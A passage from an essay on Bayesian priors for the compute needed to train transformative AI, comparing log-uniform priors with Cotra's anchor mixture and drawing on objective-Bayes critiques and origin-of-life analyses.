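| Rising in a straight line from zero at L | 2.8% | 47% |
| Rising to a peak halfway, then falling | 6.1% | 69% |
| Falling in a straight line to zero at U | 9.1% | 61% |
| Repeated trials | 8.3% | 48% |

All of these figures are within a factor of two of the log-uniform result, although the highest figure for the next OOM is more than three times the lowest. The differences are much smaller over ten OOMs, because most of the probability between the bounds has to fall in that range whatever the prior's shape. So the log-uniform prior is a better guide to the next decade or so of growth in compute than to the next year.

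Less moderate shapes easily break the limit. A prior uniform in C, for instance, puts nearly all its probability in the last OOM or two and practically none in the next OOM, so Davidson would not accept it as an expression of deep uncertainty. He acknowledged that his argument was not conclusive and named eleven families of distributions that someone might still try, including the log-normal, which is a bell curve over the exponent. He thought a log-normal over compute could be reasonable if there was an end-point to justify how fast its upper tail falls.

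### Cotra's weighted mixture

Cotra's distribution is the best-known alternative whose shape is backed by an argument. She gave the lifetime and evolution anchors a spread of about five OOMs, meaning that C could easily be that far from the central estimate. The lifetime curve has a long upward tail and the evolution curve a long downward one, so both are skewed towards the middle of the range.

A simplified version keeps her weights but replaces each curve with an even spread from five OOMs below its median to five above, which makes it easier to compare with a log-uniform prior.

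| Hypothesis | Weight | Range in the simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10^23 to 10^33 FLOP |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 10^28.5 to 10^38.5 FLOP |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 10^29.5 to 10^39.5 FLOP |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 10^33 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10^36 to 10^46 FLOP |
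| More than any of these | 10% | Not specified |

Only the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses cover the OOM from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. They contribute 0.5% and 2%, and dividing by the 96% that remains after past failures gives 2.6%, half the log-uniform figure. But over the next ten OOMs, the simplified mixture gives 61%, compared with 53% for the log-uniform prior. Its probability is highest between 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP, where four of the hypotheses overlap and each OOM has 7.5% before this division.

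The two forecasts differ most at the amounts of compute that developers are now reaching. Cotra gave low requirements little weight partly because AI companies were not yet earning what she would have expected if TAI were nearly affordable. That argument was good in 2020 but is weaker now that companies spend enormous sums on AI and their models do a lot of valuable work, so the simplified mixture probably gives too little weight to the next OOM. The log-uniform prior gives it more weight, but only because it does not account for Cotra's argument.

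Forecasts can also agree about a date while disagreeing about the distribution of C, because they can assume different rates of growth in compute. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* puts a 47% probability on TAI before 2043. Starting from GPT-4's training compute, a log-uniform prior with Davidson's inputs reaches 47% after 9.7 more OOMs. That would take twenty years if compute grew roughly threefold a year, but less than seven years if it grew by 1.48 OOMs a year.

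### The warning from statistics

Statisticians argued about priors like this one long before anyone applied them to AI. Objective Bayesian analysis tries to choose priors by a general rule, so that the result depends on the model and the data rather than on one person's opinions. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, Berger (2006) defends formal versions of this approach but urges more caution about casual ones.

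Berger, Bernardo and Sun explain in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that casually cutting off a vague prior at convenient bounds does not really solve the problem if the data could not turn the unbounded prior into a proper distribution. The answer will then depend strongly on where the statistician put the bounds.

One of Berger and colleagues' examples uses a log-uniform prior. Suppose researchers measure average exam scores at five schools and want to know how much the true averages vary. Even if the measured averages differ, the differences might be entirely measurement error, so the data can never rule out a true variance very close to zero. A log-uniform prior on the variance has infinitely many OOMs near zero. With their illustrative data and a measurement error variance of 1, cutting the prior off at 10^−4 gives a 45% chance that the true variance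 is below 0.01. With the same data, cutting it off at 10^−12 gives an 80% chance.

The compute requirement has the same problem at its upper bound, because failed training runs never rule out very high values of C. With no tail, moving U from 10^41 to 10^55 FLOP doubles the remaining range on a log scale and halves the chance that C lies in the next order of magnitude, from 7.1% to 3.6%.

#### The origin of life

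Spiegel and Turner's study of the origin of life is a closer parallel. It compared log-uniform and uniform priors on the rate at which life arises, and also tried a prior that is uniform in the average waiting time for life to appear. The evidence changed almost nothing under either uniform prior, so the uniform prior on the rate led to the conclusion that life arises easily, while the one on the waiting time led to the conclusion that life is probably rare.

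They traced this to the weakness of the evidence. Life on Earth appeared early in the period that left enough time for intelligent observers to evolve. If life arises easily, an early start is almost certain. If life is extremely rare, it is equally likely to have begun at any point in that period on a planet with observers. The evidence therefore favours the hypothesis that life arises easily by roughly the length of the period divided by the time life took to appear. This ratio is about 15 under Spiegel and Turner's optimistic assumptions and only 1.1 under their conservative ones. By a common convention, a ratio below 10 is not strong evidence.

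The ratio stops growing at very low rates, because one origin per trillion years fits the evidence about as well as one per quadrillion. Even in the optimistic case, each OOM of very low rates, however low, keeps about a fifteenth of the weight of each OOM of high rates. Someone can therefore make rare life as probable as they like by extending the log-uniform prior far enough downwards.

The evidence about C is weaker still. If C is between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, with every OOM equally likely, there was a 70% chance of reaching 10^27 FLOP without TAI. If C is above 10^41 FLOP, that outcome was certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.4, which only raises the probability reserved for the tail above 10^41 FLOP from 20% to 26%.

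#### Looking for a prior without arbitrary bounds

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, objected that a log-uniform prior is not objective, because someone must choose its bounds. He suggested using the fraction of cases in which life would appear if Earth's history ran again many times, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever anyone believes about biology. He also found that, under any prior, the earliest undisputed fossils favour a rapid origin of life over a slow one by at least 2.8 to 1. If disputed traces of carbon in older rocks came from living things, the ratio rises to 8.7 to 1.

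Neither approach helps much with C. One could define a fraction such as C/(C + 10^31 FLOP), which lies between 0 and 1, but this requires choosing 10^31 FLOP as the halfway point, and that choice would affect the result as the bounds did. One can compare hypotheses without a prior, but the result is the ratio of 1.4, which is too weak to support a forecast.

### Why forecasters still need some prior

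The criticism would be decisive if a neutral alternative existed, but even statisticians who favour objective methods don't promise one. Berger and colleagues write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity" and treat objective priors as conventions that statisticians agree to use because they work well. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, goes further and argues that all Bayesian work is inherently subjective. He holds that a diffuse prior only sometimes helps to produce well-calibrated forecasts, in which, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

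Nobody can check calibration for C in this way, because TAI will first arrive only once. *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), a blog post that responds to Berger's article and shares its title, recommends vague but proper priors combined with checks of the model against data. The log-uniform prior passes the obvious check, because it gave TAI a 24% chance of needing no more than 10^27 FLOP, which makes the absence of TAI unsurprising. But the other values of U in the table pass just as easily. A better check would apply the same method to earlier achievements, such as mastering Go, to see whether bounds chosen in advance gave sensible probabilities.

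More elaborate forecasts also depend on subjective inputs. Cotra gave a combined weight of 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less compute, and said she could see how someone might choose a figure closer to a third. Scaling those five weights down proportionally to total a third lowers the simplified mixture's chance for the next OOM from 2.6% to 1.1%. That is a larger relative change than moving U from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP makes in the log-uniform prior. Her method does let people argue about each hypothesis separately and change its weight in response to new evidence about, say, horizon lengths, which a log-uniform prior has no way to incorporate.

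The log-uniform prior lets anyone see where the result comes from. It has two bounds and a tail, and a reader who rejects one of them can redo the calculation in a line. This is only an advantage if forecasters say how much their choices matter. *Reference Analysis* warns that simple flat priors often hide unwarranted assumptions that can dominate an analysis, and a forecaster who reports only 5.3% would be hiding them. Berger and colleagues ask anyone who cuts off a prior to study carefully how the cut-offs affect the answer. For C, the chance for the next OOM ranges from 2.2% to 10.5% as U varies from 10^35 to 10^47 FLOP and the initial tail from 10% to 50%.
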